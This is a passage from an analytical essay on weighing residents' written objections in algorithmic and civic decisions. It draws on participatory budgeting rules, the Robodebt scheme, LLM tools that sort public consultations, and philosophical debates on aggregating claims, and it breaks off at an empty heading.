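
Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, applied both rules to the ballots from 345 past elections. Compared with a simple count, Equal Shares reduced public space's share of spending by an average of 7 percentage points, greenery's by 6 and public transport's by 5, while culture, education and welfare gained. These elections had all used simple counts, and people might have proposed cheaper projects if they had known the rule would be different. In Aarau and Wieliczka, which had planned their votes around Equal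 Shares, public space and greenery lost less.

If Lisbon followed the same pattern, the method would bring greenery's share of winning projects closer to its share of complaints, but the gap would widen for public space and culture. Public space already had too few winners relative to its complaints, and culture had too many. A rule can therefore treat voters more fairly while making the winning projects match the complaints less well.

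### What the ballots leave out

Under extended justified representation, a group can claim only projects that are on the ballot. If the rules keep street cleaning off the ballot, 400 voters who all want cleaner streets have no claim to it, however dirty their streets are.

The size of a claim also depends on how many people make it. Suppose the 1,000 residents who are waiting for repairs in the invented city vote on a budget of 100,000. The 100 ramp users are entitled to 10,000 between them. If repairing the ramps costs 10,000, they can demand it. If it costs 30,000, they can't, and it makes no difference that some of them are unable to leave home. (Whether greater need should entitle people to more than an equal share is a separate question.)

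The basic test also counts projects without measuring how much people value each one. In a 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris, a sports facility costing €560,000 got 775 votes, and €3,000 of materials for a school board-game project got 670. Peters and colleagues doubt that voters valued the two almost equally. Their full version of the method lets people give each project a numerical value and charges them in proportion to that value. But Rey and Maly warn that any measure of satisfaction based on ballots is only a proxy, because voters may vote strategically or be unable to express their preferences fully.

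Another gap is that a ballot with only approvals can't distinguish a voter who dislikes an option from one who doesn't care about it, as Talmon and Page (2021) note in *Proportionality in Committee Selection with Negative Feelings*. Lisbon's draft rules for 2025/26 give each voter one vote for a project and one against another, and rank projects by the difference. Officials could see from the votes against that people object to a new cycle lane, but not why. One person might oppose it because it blocks a wheelchair ramp and another because it removes a parking space. Moving the lane two metres might resolve the first objection, and the person who raised it could say so in a written comment.

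Most importantly, the city can use ballots to identify only groups whose members want the same projects. The woman with the broken ramp and the man with night blindness would vote for different repairs, so they could not use the ballots to prove that they share a claim. The city could recognize their shared claim if it grouped people by the reasons in their letters.

### Budgeting from written preferences

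Language models make it more practical to base a budget on what residents write. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested three models from 2024 on 24 small experimental elections. In each, about 75 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, had voted on 10 or 20 projects. The models had to choose projects that fitted the budget and maximized voters' total utility, measured from their ballots.

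The models received the votes as numbers, as text, or not at all. Without the votes, they had to guess people's preferences from their age, sex and education. A score of 1 means a model's choice did as well as a standard algorithm that repeatedly adds the project with the most utility per dollar.

| What the models received | Average score | Best score | Answers that followed the format and the budget |
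|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 0.67 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Votes as text | 0.70 | 0.84 | 75% |
| No votes | 0.68 | 0.82 | 72% |

Damle and Faltings suggest that language models may do better with preferences in text than with structured votes, but the average scores are very close and the best result came from the votes. The models also did as well on average without any votes as with them, so they can't have made much use of them. Some mistakes were basic, such as when one model stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget instead of continuing until no other project fit. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

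The test is also a poor guide to what residents' own writing could add, because GPT-4o wrote all the text by turning the ballots into sentences. The text therefore contained no reasons for the votes and nothing about needs that the projects failed to meet. The score came from the same ballots, so a model that noticed such a need and chose projects to address it would not have scored higher, and might have scored lower.

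In a better test, residents would write about what they need and why before seeing the list of projects. A language model could then identify the reasons they share, and a fixed rule such as Equal Shares could calculate the budget. The result without votes suggests that a model might guess what people want from their age and education, and so produce a plausible budget without really using their letters. The city could check this by swapping letters between residents of different ages and backgrounds and running the model again. If the model attributed much the same needs to each person as before, it would be relying on their age and background rather than their letters.

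## Checking whether an objection is right

The letters could be wrong even if a language model reported every one faithfully. People misremember dates, blame the wrong cause, or assume that the whole city has the problem on their street. An operator has to check whether an objection is true before changing anything, and how to check depends on what the objection claims.

### Factual, causal and evaluative objections

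Someone making a factual objection claims that the system's data are wrong, for example that the city's website lists a broken ramp as mended. Someone making a causal objection claims that the system causes a particular harm, for example that the scheduling program is the reason ramps stay broken for a month. Someone making an evaluative objection claims that a harm should count, or should count for more than it does. Data can settle factual and causal objections, but settling an evaluative objection requires a value judgment.

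Many letters contain all three kinds of claim. The woman who cannot leave home states that fact about herself, and implies both that the city's schedule keeps her there and that this is worse than an ordinary delay. An official who doesn't separate these claims may dismiss the fact because he disagrees with the value judgment.

The official's first job is to group messages by the claim they make rather than by subject. The woman's letter about a ramp belongs with the letter about a lamp from the man with night blindness, because they make the same claim. It doesn't belong with a letter complaining that a new ramp is ugly.

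He then has to state the claim so that evidence could refute it, for example as "People who report a broken ramp cannot leave home until a crew repairs it" rather than "Ramp delays are ruining lives," which is too vague.

The test needs data that the metric doesn't use. The average wait under Plan A is 4.8 days whether ramp users are confined or merely inconvenienced, so the official can't learn anything about confinement from it. But he could phone all 100 of them. Suppose 30 say they are confined and 70 say they have another way out. The claim is false as stated but true of the 30, and the difference affects the choice of plan. Confinement now adds 0.9 days per request under Plan A and 0.3 under Plan B. With a penalty of *w* for each such day, Plan A scores 4.8 + 0.9*w* and Plan B scores 5.5 + 0.3*w*, so Plan B wins only if *w* exceeds about 1.17. The threshold was 0.35 when the city assumed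 that all 100 were confined. The calls therefore change how large *w* must be for Plan B to win, but they don't determine what *w* should be.

The official also has to check what causes the delay. Ramps wait thirty days under Plan A and ten under Plan B, so the program's choice of Plan A adds twenty days. If a parts shortage would instead hold up every ramp for thirty days under either plan, a new metric would delay other people's repairs without helping the person who objected.

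The correction should depend on what the city finds. As with the two residents' ramps, the city should correct the one case if a record is wrong, and change the metric if it omits a factor. Before the metric changes, somebody with the authority to do so has to decide how much a day indoors should count. If the program relies on a false assumption, the city has to change how the program treats everybody the assumption affects.

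### The arithmetic of Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients by falsely assuming that their earnings were spread evenly over time. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The Department of Human Services compared what people had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system averaged the earnings over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the average was too high for the benefit paid in any fortnight, the system treated that fortnight as an overpayment.

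Suppose a man earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring that he earns nothing. His total for the year is 26,000 dollars, so averaging assigns him 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which he had no work. If his benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200 (an invented rate), the system would calculate that he had been overpaid 400 dollars each fortnight, giving him a false debt of 5,200 dollars.

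His objection would be "I was not working then." This is a factual claim about him, and it identifies the faulty assumption that people earn evenly through the year. The tax office's figure can't show whether he is right, because 26,000 dollars is the correct total both for him and for someone who earned 1,000 every fortnight. His payslips or a call to his employer could. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year by contacting the recipient and, where necessary, requiring details from the employer. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies with as little human involvement as possible, because the expected savings depended on it.

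The department could also have checked the assumption for recipients as a group. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he warned about the problem in 2017.

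Nobody needed to settle an objection about values first, because the law already based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had little or no income. But adding up the debts raised would not have revealed the error, since a false debt of 5,200 dollars increases the total as much as a true one.

### Correct objections that changed only single cases

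The full online system started in September 2016. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, wrote to the responsible minister with a reasoned objection to the averaging rule itself. It explained that averaging produced errors because it ignored what people had actually earned each fortnight. The government kept the rule and attacked its critics in the media. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those who had been through the system.

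An outside check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. But the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had received advice from its own lawyers in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials supplied the 2014 advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during this investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. An investigator who depends on the operator for documents can evidently reach the wrong conclusion,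 even when a few payslips would have been enough to settle the question.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and made the same ruling four more times that year. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. These figures don't measure the scheme's error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample. But Carney's reasoning applied to every debt based only on an average, whether or not the person had appealed.

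When the department lost a case, it obtained other evidence of that person's income but went on averaging everyone else's. It did not appeal against Carney's rulings, and few outsiders knew about them because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who had run the department's internal reviews admitted she never read a key 2017 ruling.

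In 2018, another ruling and an article by Carney prompted the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. In August, the firm sent a draft advising that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalized or act on it.

Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In one of them, the Department of Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who said in September that an average could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone that November, almost three years after the December 2016 letter. It later agreed to refund 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancel 1.751 billion dollars in debts.

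Tribunal members had checked the objection hundreds of times, so the difficulty of checking it explains little of the delay. Nobody with the power to change the rule had to respond to the pattern in their decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify significant tribunal rulings and report them to senior staff. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

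Robodebt applied the same fixed rule to everyone, so an auditor could find the faulty assumption by reading the rule. A system that learns from data may contain a similar assumption that nobody wrote down. An auditor would have to test for it, for example by entering records for two people with the same annual earnings but different working months and comparing the debts. The system might also average some people's earnings and not others', and then one successful appeal would reveal much less about the remaining cases.

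### Objections that changed a rule

Users' complaints about the April 2025 GPT-4o update had a much faster effect, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The complaints were public and easy to reproduce, so OpenAI could hardly treat them as isolated cases. It also had a commercial reason to act, because its users, unlike welfare recipients, could switch to another provider.

Regulations provide a larger sample than AI systems do. When a US agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments, and courts have read the law as requiring it to respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to extract 13.6 million claims and match them to parts of the rules. Agencies expressed agreement with 25 percent of the comments they responded to,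 partial agreement with 11 percent and disagreement with 35 percent.

When agencies modified part of a proposed rule, they directly adopted the wording of 11 percent of the comments matched to that part and took up the substance of another 12 percent in their own words. For newly added parts, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. These percentages leave out the parts that agencies kept unchanged, which were more than six times as numerous as the modified ones, so they don't measure a commenter's chances of success. Agencies can also adopt a comment for political reasons, so adoption doesn't show that the comment was right.

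Asking a language model for likely objections is probably not an adequate substitute for waiting for people to send them. Spangher and colleagues had models comment on proposed rules, and only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched what people had written. The models' criticisms were general, with few of the citations and personal experiences that people included. Most of the models also agreed with labour unions less than with any other group. A model has no experience of waiting for a ramp, so it may well miss the problem in the woman's letter, but it could still help an official find her letter among thousands of others.

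### How well language models sort responses

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, sorts responses to public consultations. It proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns themes to every response. Horton (2025), in *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days*, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government's page *Consult* (2026) says that demand exceeds capacity and that the tool will roll out across government in 2027.

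In the largest published test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The main measure was the F1 score, which falls when themes are missed or wrongly added. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, Consult has found half of the reviewer's themes and added no wrong ones, so its score is 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1), or 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. Consult did about equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities. Makinson and colleagues' *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2025) covers an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reports that Consult scored 0.76 and ranked themes in nearly the same order as expert reviewers did.

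The comparison in the benefits test is biased towards Consult because every reviewer started from Consult's answers and changed only what seemed wrong. Reviewers left 73 percent of responses unchanged. If two reviewers each did so independently, both would leave only 53 percent unchanged and disagree about many of the rest. Two people who edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than either differs from the draft. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Consult sorts responses as well as a person starting from scratch.

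The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a fairer test of a similar tool. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when compared with people who had sorted the responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when compared with reviewers who started from its answers. The two tests used different consultations, so anchoring on the tool's answers may explain only part of the gap. In the blind test, the tool also found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, which is useful for a first draft, but an official who relied on it alone would have missed about a quarter of the themes.

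Reasoned objections may be harder to sort than other messages because they are longer. Borchers, Habash and Bittner, in *Developing Machine Learning Models for the Analysis of Citizens’ Contributions from E-Participation*, classified about 17,000 contributions to German planning projects by topic. An older kind of classifier scored 0.77 on contributions of one to five words and 0.67 on those of eight to twelve. The paper suggests that organizers might encourage brief contributions to make processing more efficient. This would be a mistake for an operator looking for errors in a metric, because a message like "fix the ramps" is easy to classify but leaves out the reason. Modern language models can probably handle longer messages well enough that operators wouldn't need to ask for short ones.

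### Reasons that only a few people give

Very few messages may mention an omitted factor, and the published tests provide the least evidence about such cases. When the Incubator for AI checked whether Consult ranked themes in the same order as reviewers, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses to a question. This is sensible for finding out what most people said, but the good result doesn't cover rare reasons.

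The transport department's tool searches separately for rare themes that may matter to policy, called "golden insights". The tool had found 90 percent of the 749 golden insights on reviewers' final lists. But the reviewers had seen the tool's suggestions and read only a random sample of the responses themselves. If one response in a thousand gives a particular reason, a sample of 200 has only an 18 percent chance of including it, so the tool could miss that reason without any reviewer noticing.

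By the same calculation, analysts working without the tool would usually miss the reason too, because the Department for Transport advises them to draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. The tool at least processes every response.

Even if sorting preserves a rare reason, a summary may leave it out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summaries of public opinion. In one part of the study, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs, and another 1,000 described how AI was changing their lives. Participants said whether they thought their own opinion differed from most people's. The researchers scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions that participants considered unusual for this reason scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

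People can be wrong about whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions with rare content. These opinions scored lower with most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen opinions, the difference was at most 0.002, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the gaps are fairly small, and the scores came from a trained model whose judgments correlated only moderately with people's. An average score also can't show how often a summary left out a reason completely. Newer models may do better, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still describes preserving minority views in such summaries as difficult.

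An official looking for omitted factors should therefore read some of the original messages, starting with those that fit no theme. In the benefits consultation part of the test, reviewers marked 4.5 percent of the 70,738 responses, or about 3,200, "None of the above", meaning that the response made a real point that wasn't on the list. The Incubator for AI took the low figure as reassurance that the list contained all the common themes, and it probably did, but a reason that nobody had thought of would most likely be among those 3,200. At the reviewers' median pace of 19 seconds per response, one person could read them all in about 17 hours, though judging whether each contained a new objection would take longer.

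## How to weigh objections held by a few

Suppose an official finds the woman's letter among the responses that fit no theme, and his calls confirm that all 100 ramp users are stuck at home. He still has to decide how to weigh this against the three extra days Plan B would impose on each of 900 other people. Philosophers have argued about choices like this for half a century, and AI researchers have turned some of their answers into training methods.

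### Three choices for the city

The first choice is between Plan A and Plan B. The second is between Plan B and a new Plan C, under which every repair of a ramp or a street lamp takes nine days. The third is in a much larger city, which can either mend one ramp today or leave it broken for ten years to spare 40,000 people one day's wait each. In the table, every day of waiting counts equally.

| Rule | A or B? | B or C? | Mend the ramp, or spare 40,000 people a day? |
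|---|---|---|---|
| Add up gains and losses | A | B | Spare the 40,000 |
| Protect the worst-off group | B | C | Mend the ramp |
| Give way to the strongest individual complaint | B | B | Mend the ramp |
| Add up only claims of comparable seriousness | B, if three days' delay is trivial beside twenty days at home | B | Mend the ramp |

### Adding up

As before, adding up the days favours Plan A, by 2,700 to 2,000. This rule is attractive because it counts a day the same whoever loses it. It can also reflect the woman's letter by giving extra weight to each day without a ramp, and Plan B wins if that weight is above 1.35.

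The third choice is harder to accept. Ten years is 3,650 days, so if each day counted as ten ordinary ones, the 40,000 people would still outweigh them. If each counted as a hundred, it would take more than 365,000 people to do so. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, notes that standard theories that give extra weight to the badly off have the same problem. As long as the extra weight is finite, enough small benefits will outweigh a life.

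### Taurek's challenge

The American philosopher John Taurek denied that such totals mean anything. In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) argued that "suffering is not additive in this way" because many people's minor headaches never add up to one person's migraine. Similarly, nobody in the city would wait 2,700 extra days under Plan B, but nobody would get 2,000 days back either, so his argument undermines the ramp users' total as well.

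The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* illustrates the problem with six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer stands to lose the same thing. Tossing a coin gives each an even chance of rescue, and any other odds would give somebody a worse chance.

One reply is that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four should then break the tie. If the lifeguard tosses a coin anyway, she acts as if those four were not there. But this reply assumes that an extra person on one side must break a tie, which Taurek denied.

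Other critics argue that Taurek's view is inconsistent. Someone who thinks numbers don't count may be indifferent between saving one person and saving five others, and also between saving the one and saving those five plus a sixth. Yet saving all six is clearly better than saving only the five. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen (2014) argues that the view leads to inconsistent choices, which is a good reason to reject it. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) agrees that Taurek must give up the usual assumption that "better than" is transitive, but thinks his view can survive without it.

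Taurek counted only losses *to* people, which he held can't be summed across different people. He excluded the loss *of* people because counting it would treat them like objects. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) replies that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

Another argument for counting appeals to people's prospects. A swimmer who doesn't yet know which rock she will be on has five chances in six of rescue if the lifeguard goes to the larger group, and only one in two if the lifeguard tosses a coin. This is a good reason for the lifeguard to count, but it is less persuasive in the city. A resident who might need any kind of repair could prefer Plan A in advance because its average wait is shorter, but a wheelchair user doesn't have that reason because she already knows she will be among the 100.

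### Protecting the worst-off group

Philosophers call this rule maximin. Under it, the city picks the plan whose worst-off group fares best, which is Plan B. The rule prevents a city from making its worst-served residents wait even longer for everyone else's convenience.

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues built this rule into a training method called MaxMin-RLHF. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a separate reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is least satisfied. The researchers reported average win rates over 16 percent better than ordinary RLHF's, and over 33 percent better for minority groups, with no loss to the majority.

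A plan is easy to judge when it helps some people and makes nobody worse off. Plan C shortens the wait for the 100 ramp users by one day but lengthens it for the other 900 people by four. An operator using maximin would still favour it, although it adds 3,600 days of waiting to save 100. The result also depends on how the operator draws the groups. If it sorts people by type of repair, the man with night blindness is counted among the 900.

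### The strongest complaint

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. In the 1998 version, each person could object only on their own behalf, and many small complaints could not together outweigh a large one. Suppose a ramp user loses twenty days if the city keeps Plan A, and an ordinary resident loses three if it switches. On this view, the city should switch whether there are 900 ordinary residents or 900,000. It could justify the switch to each of them by pointing out that a ramp user would have lost much more under Plan A.

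Unlike maximin, this rule makes the strength of a complaint depend on what a person stands to lose as well as on how badly off they are. Under Plan C, an ordinary resident loses four days and a ramp user gains one, so the resident has the stronger complaint unless a day without a ramp is at least four times as bad as a day the resident loses.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, adapted here to ramps, shows where the rule fails. Suppose 1,000 people each face 100 days without a ramp. The city can mend one person's ramp immediately, or mend every ramp ten days sooner. That person would wait 90 days longer under the second option, while everyone else would wait only ten days longer under the first. Her complaint is the strongest, so the rule requires the city to save her 100 days instead of saving all the ramp users a total of 10,000 days.

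In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says he was wrong to rule out ever adding up different people's reasons. If morality requires justification to everyone, the lone swimmer has to consider the reasons of all five people on the other rock, not just the strongest. One of those reasons balances his own, and he has nothing to set against the other four.

Each of the five would lose just as much by drowning alone. But accepting an objection from any one of them means fewer people drown, because a principle that saves one of the five saves the other four too. Each of the five can therefore reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save only the one other person.

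Applying this to the repairs requires knowing how many smaller burdens counterbalance a larger one, and Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this. There are nine ordinary residents for every ramp user. The ramp users can reasonably reject Plan A if it takes more than nine three-day delays to counterbalance one person's extra twenty days at home, but not if it takes fewer. Nine such delays total 27 days, which is 1.35 times twenty, so the break-even point is the same as in simple addition. The revised theory differs from addition mainly in which burdens it allows people to count.

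### Limited aggregation

Many people think that preventing enough cases of paralysis could be more important than saving one life, but that preventing any number of headaches could not. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a rule that fits both judgments, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker adds up the claims that count on each side and helps the side with the larger total.

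Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough by imagining the weaker claimant choosing between his own interest and a stranger's, with as much concern for himself as morality permits. A man may use his own resources to save himself from paraplegia instead of curing a stranger's fatal illness, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

Most people would probably say that a city resident with one repair crew couldn't decently use it to get his street lamp mended three days sooner if that left a stranger stuck at home for another twenty days. On that view, the 900 claims drop out and Plan B wins, however many ordinary residents there are. The answer is less obvious for the man with night blindness, who would be stuck at home for three more evenings himself. The city's list of jobs doesn't show the difference between these cases, so the city needs people's reasons even to decide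 which claims to add up.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 percent gave answers consistent only with limited aggregation. Another 31 percent would save the life in both cases, and 4 percent would let enough cases of paralysis or enough headaches outweigh the life. Most respondents were philosophers or philosophy students, so the survey is weak evidence of what residents would think.

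The rule causes problems when each side has claims of different strengths. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and that mild impairments are too minor to count against a death. A doctor who can save either one dying person or ten people from severe impairment should then save the ten. Suppose ten people with mild impairments are then added to each side. If a claim counts only when it is comparable to the strongest claim on the opposite side, the mild impairments count on the dying person's side but not on the other. The identical additions therefore help only the dying person's side, and could reverse the decision if it was close.

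If the doctor instead compared every claim with the strongest one on *either* side, a winning group could lose because someone with a stronger claim joined it. For example, 200 people with mild impairments would beat the ten with severe ones. But if a dying person joined the 200, their mild claims would stop counting, and the dying person alone would lose to the ten. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, a reply to a related argument by the philosopher Joe Horton, treats such results as devastating but avoidable. It accepts a milder oddity, that two groups can each beat another group but lose when the two winners are combined against the two losers.

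Scanlon also doubts that a claim's seriousness alone decides whether it counts. In his best-known example, a television company can relieve an injured technician's severe pain only by interrupting a football match. The viewers' enjoyment doesn't count against his pain, however many are watching, but it does count when the company schedules routine maintenance. Similarly, a city could ignore three-day delays when weighing them against somebody's confinement at home, and still add them up when deciding which week to close the depot for training.

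### Weighting by how much a decision affects each person

An AI system makes too many decisions for anyone to compare complaints each time. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose judging a system by its effect on each person's welfare over all its decisions. Let θₙ describe how much person *n* cares about each feature of the options, and let α be the difference in features between two options. If the system picks the first option with probability *p*, the person's welfare is

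Uₙ = θₙ · ψ, where ψ is the average of (*p* − ½) × α over all decisions.

Welfare is zero if the system chooses at random. The vector ψ, called the system's impact, is the same for everyone, and people differ only in θₙ. Someone with more at stake has a larger θₙ and so has more influence on the total. When people's choices are fully consistent, ordinary RLHF loses this information because it reduces to counting votes on each question.

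Suppose the city uses Plan A in a share *p* of months and Plan B in the rest. If all days count equally, an ordinary resident's welfare is 3(*p* − ½) and a ramp user's is −20(*p* − ½). The total is highest when the city always uses Plan A, as with simple addition. The city can also set a floor, a level below which nobody's welfare may fall. If the floor is zero, *p* must be one half, which is Taurek's coin toss. If it is five days below zero, the city can use Plan A in up to three months out of four. At that limit, ramp users wait 25 days on average, and the overall average wait rises from 4.8 days under Plan A alone to about 5.

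Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a floor works like giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here the weight on ramp users rises from 1 to 1.35, where the two plans are equally good.

One test of the approach used 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Maximizing total welfare without a floor left some people worse off than if the chatbot had picked answers at random, and so did RLHF. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because of the protection they gave a small number of people. These results were calculated from recorded choices, so they don't show what would happen to users of a deployed system.

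The main difficulty is measuring how much people have at stake. A man who claimed that each day without his street lamp was as bad as 1,000 ordinary days would outweigh all 100 ramp users by himself, with 3,000 days against 2,000. Recording only which option each person prefers would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it would also ignore how much is at stake, so Plan A would win by 900 votes to 100. Written reasons offer a solution because an official can check a claim such as being confined at home.

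Letting a randomly chosen person decide each time also gives people no reason to lie. Under this rule, the city would use Plan A in nine months out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the rule can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people have strong preferences and most have weak opposing ones. They did not find that pattern in their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, but the repair example is much closer to it.

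Jury learning, an earlier method, requires the operator to choose explicitly whose judgments count. Gordon and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their model predicts how each annotator would judge a comment, and the operator specifies the make-up of a jury whose predicted judgments determine the classification. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14 percent of classifications changed. A jury that mirrored the city would have about one ramp user in ten and would pick Plan A. The operator could give ramp users more seats, but would have to justify the number.

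### Agreement across opposed groups

Other systems are designed to find proposals that opposed groups both accept. On Polis, an online discussion tool, participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. One of its measures multiplies the rates of agreement in the different groups. Suppose 95 percent of ordinary residents and 5 percent of ramp users agree with "Keep Plan A", while 70 percent of ordinary residents and 95 percent of ramp users agree with "Nobody should be stuck at home for a month". The first statement has more support overall, at 86 percent against 72.5, but the second scores higher on this measure, at 0.67 against 0.05.

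Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, works similarly. Its algorithm estimates how much of each rating reflects the rater's viewpoint, removes that part, and publishes only the notes that still score well. A note therefore usually needs support from people who tend to disagree with each other.

This approach can help a city find a principle that most residents already accept, even if they would vote for Plan A. It works less well for a need that only the minority understands. If only 10 percent of ordinary residents agreed with the second statement, its product would fall to about 0.10, even though the ramp users would be just as confined. The software might also fail to identify the ramp users as a group if they vote like everyone else on other topics. Most proposed Community Notes never appear, including accurate ones that the two sides disagree about.

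### How much the number of objectors proves

All these rules concern how much people's interests should count once the facts are known. The number of objectors is usually weak evidence about what the facts are.

Suppose the city's website lists a ramp as mended, and twenty people use it. If the ramp is still broken, each has a 5 percent chance of writing in. The chance that nobody writes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so silence from all twenty is only slight evidence that the ramp works. Silence from the thousands of residents who never use it is no evidence, because they would be silent either way.

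One letter is much more informative. Suppose that 1 percent of ramps listed as mended are broken, and that a working ramp has a 1 percent chance of attracting a mistaken letter. A letter then raises the chance that the ramp is broken from 1 percent to about 39 percent. That is easily enough to justify a visit, which will show whether the ramp is broken.

More letters add evidence only if their writers have seen the ramp themselves. If 500 people forward the first woman's letter, the city still has one observation. Agreement among people who all rely on the city's website is even weaker evidence, since an error on the website would mislead all of them.

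The number of letters is also a poor measure of how many people a problem affects. The city received one letter about confinement, but 100 people were confined. Most of the rules depend on the number of people affected, which the official found by phoning people.

### Laws that look at reasons

US rulemaking already treats the reasons in public comments separately from the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies do have to answer significant comments, which a federal appeals court described in 1977 as those that would bear on the decision if true and would require a change to the rule if adopted. Whether a comment meets this test doesn't depend on how many people send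 it, so an agency may have to answer an objection raised by only one person.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one concern. The plan covered 23 states, and commenters had asked whether its requirements would still make sense if some states dropped out. The four dissenting justices doubted that anyone had raised this concern clearly enough, but neither side's argument depended on how many people had raised it.

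Finding the important comments is getting harder. Marcum and Paine counted an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, though the early records are incomplete. They warn that a high total can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule. (Some totals are also inflated.)

English councils follow a similar principle when they decide planning applications. They must take account of "material considerations", which are reasons related to the use of land in the public interest, such as road safety or loss of daylight. A neighbour's lost view or falling house price generally doesn't count. Under national guidance, local opposition is not a ground for refusal unless it rests on valid planning reasons. One letter showing that a fire engine could not reach the new houses should therefore matter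 more than a petition with 2,000 signatures and no reasons, although the petition may well influence elected councillors.

A city could adopt the same practice by publishing an answer to each distinct reason it receives, however many people give it. It would have to be careful about which reasons it treats as relevant. If it counted only cost and speed, an official could dismiss the woman's letter, and the procedure would have the same gap as the metric.

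### Whether a minority gets a veto

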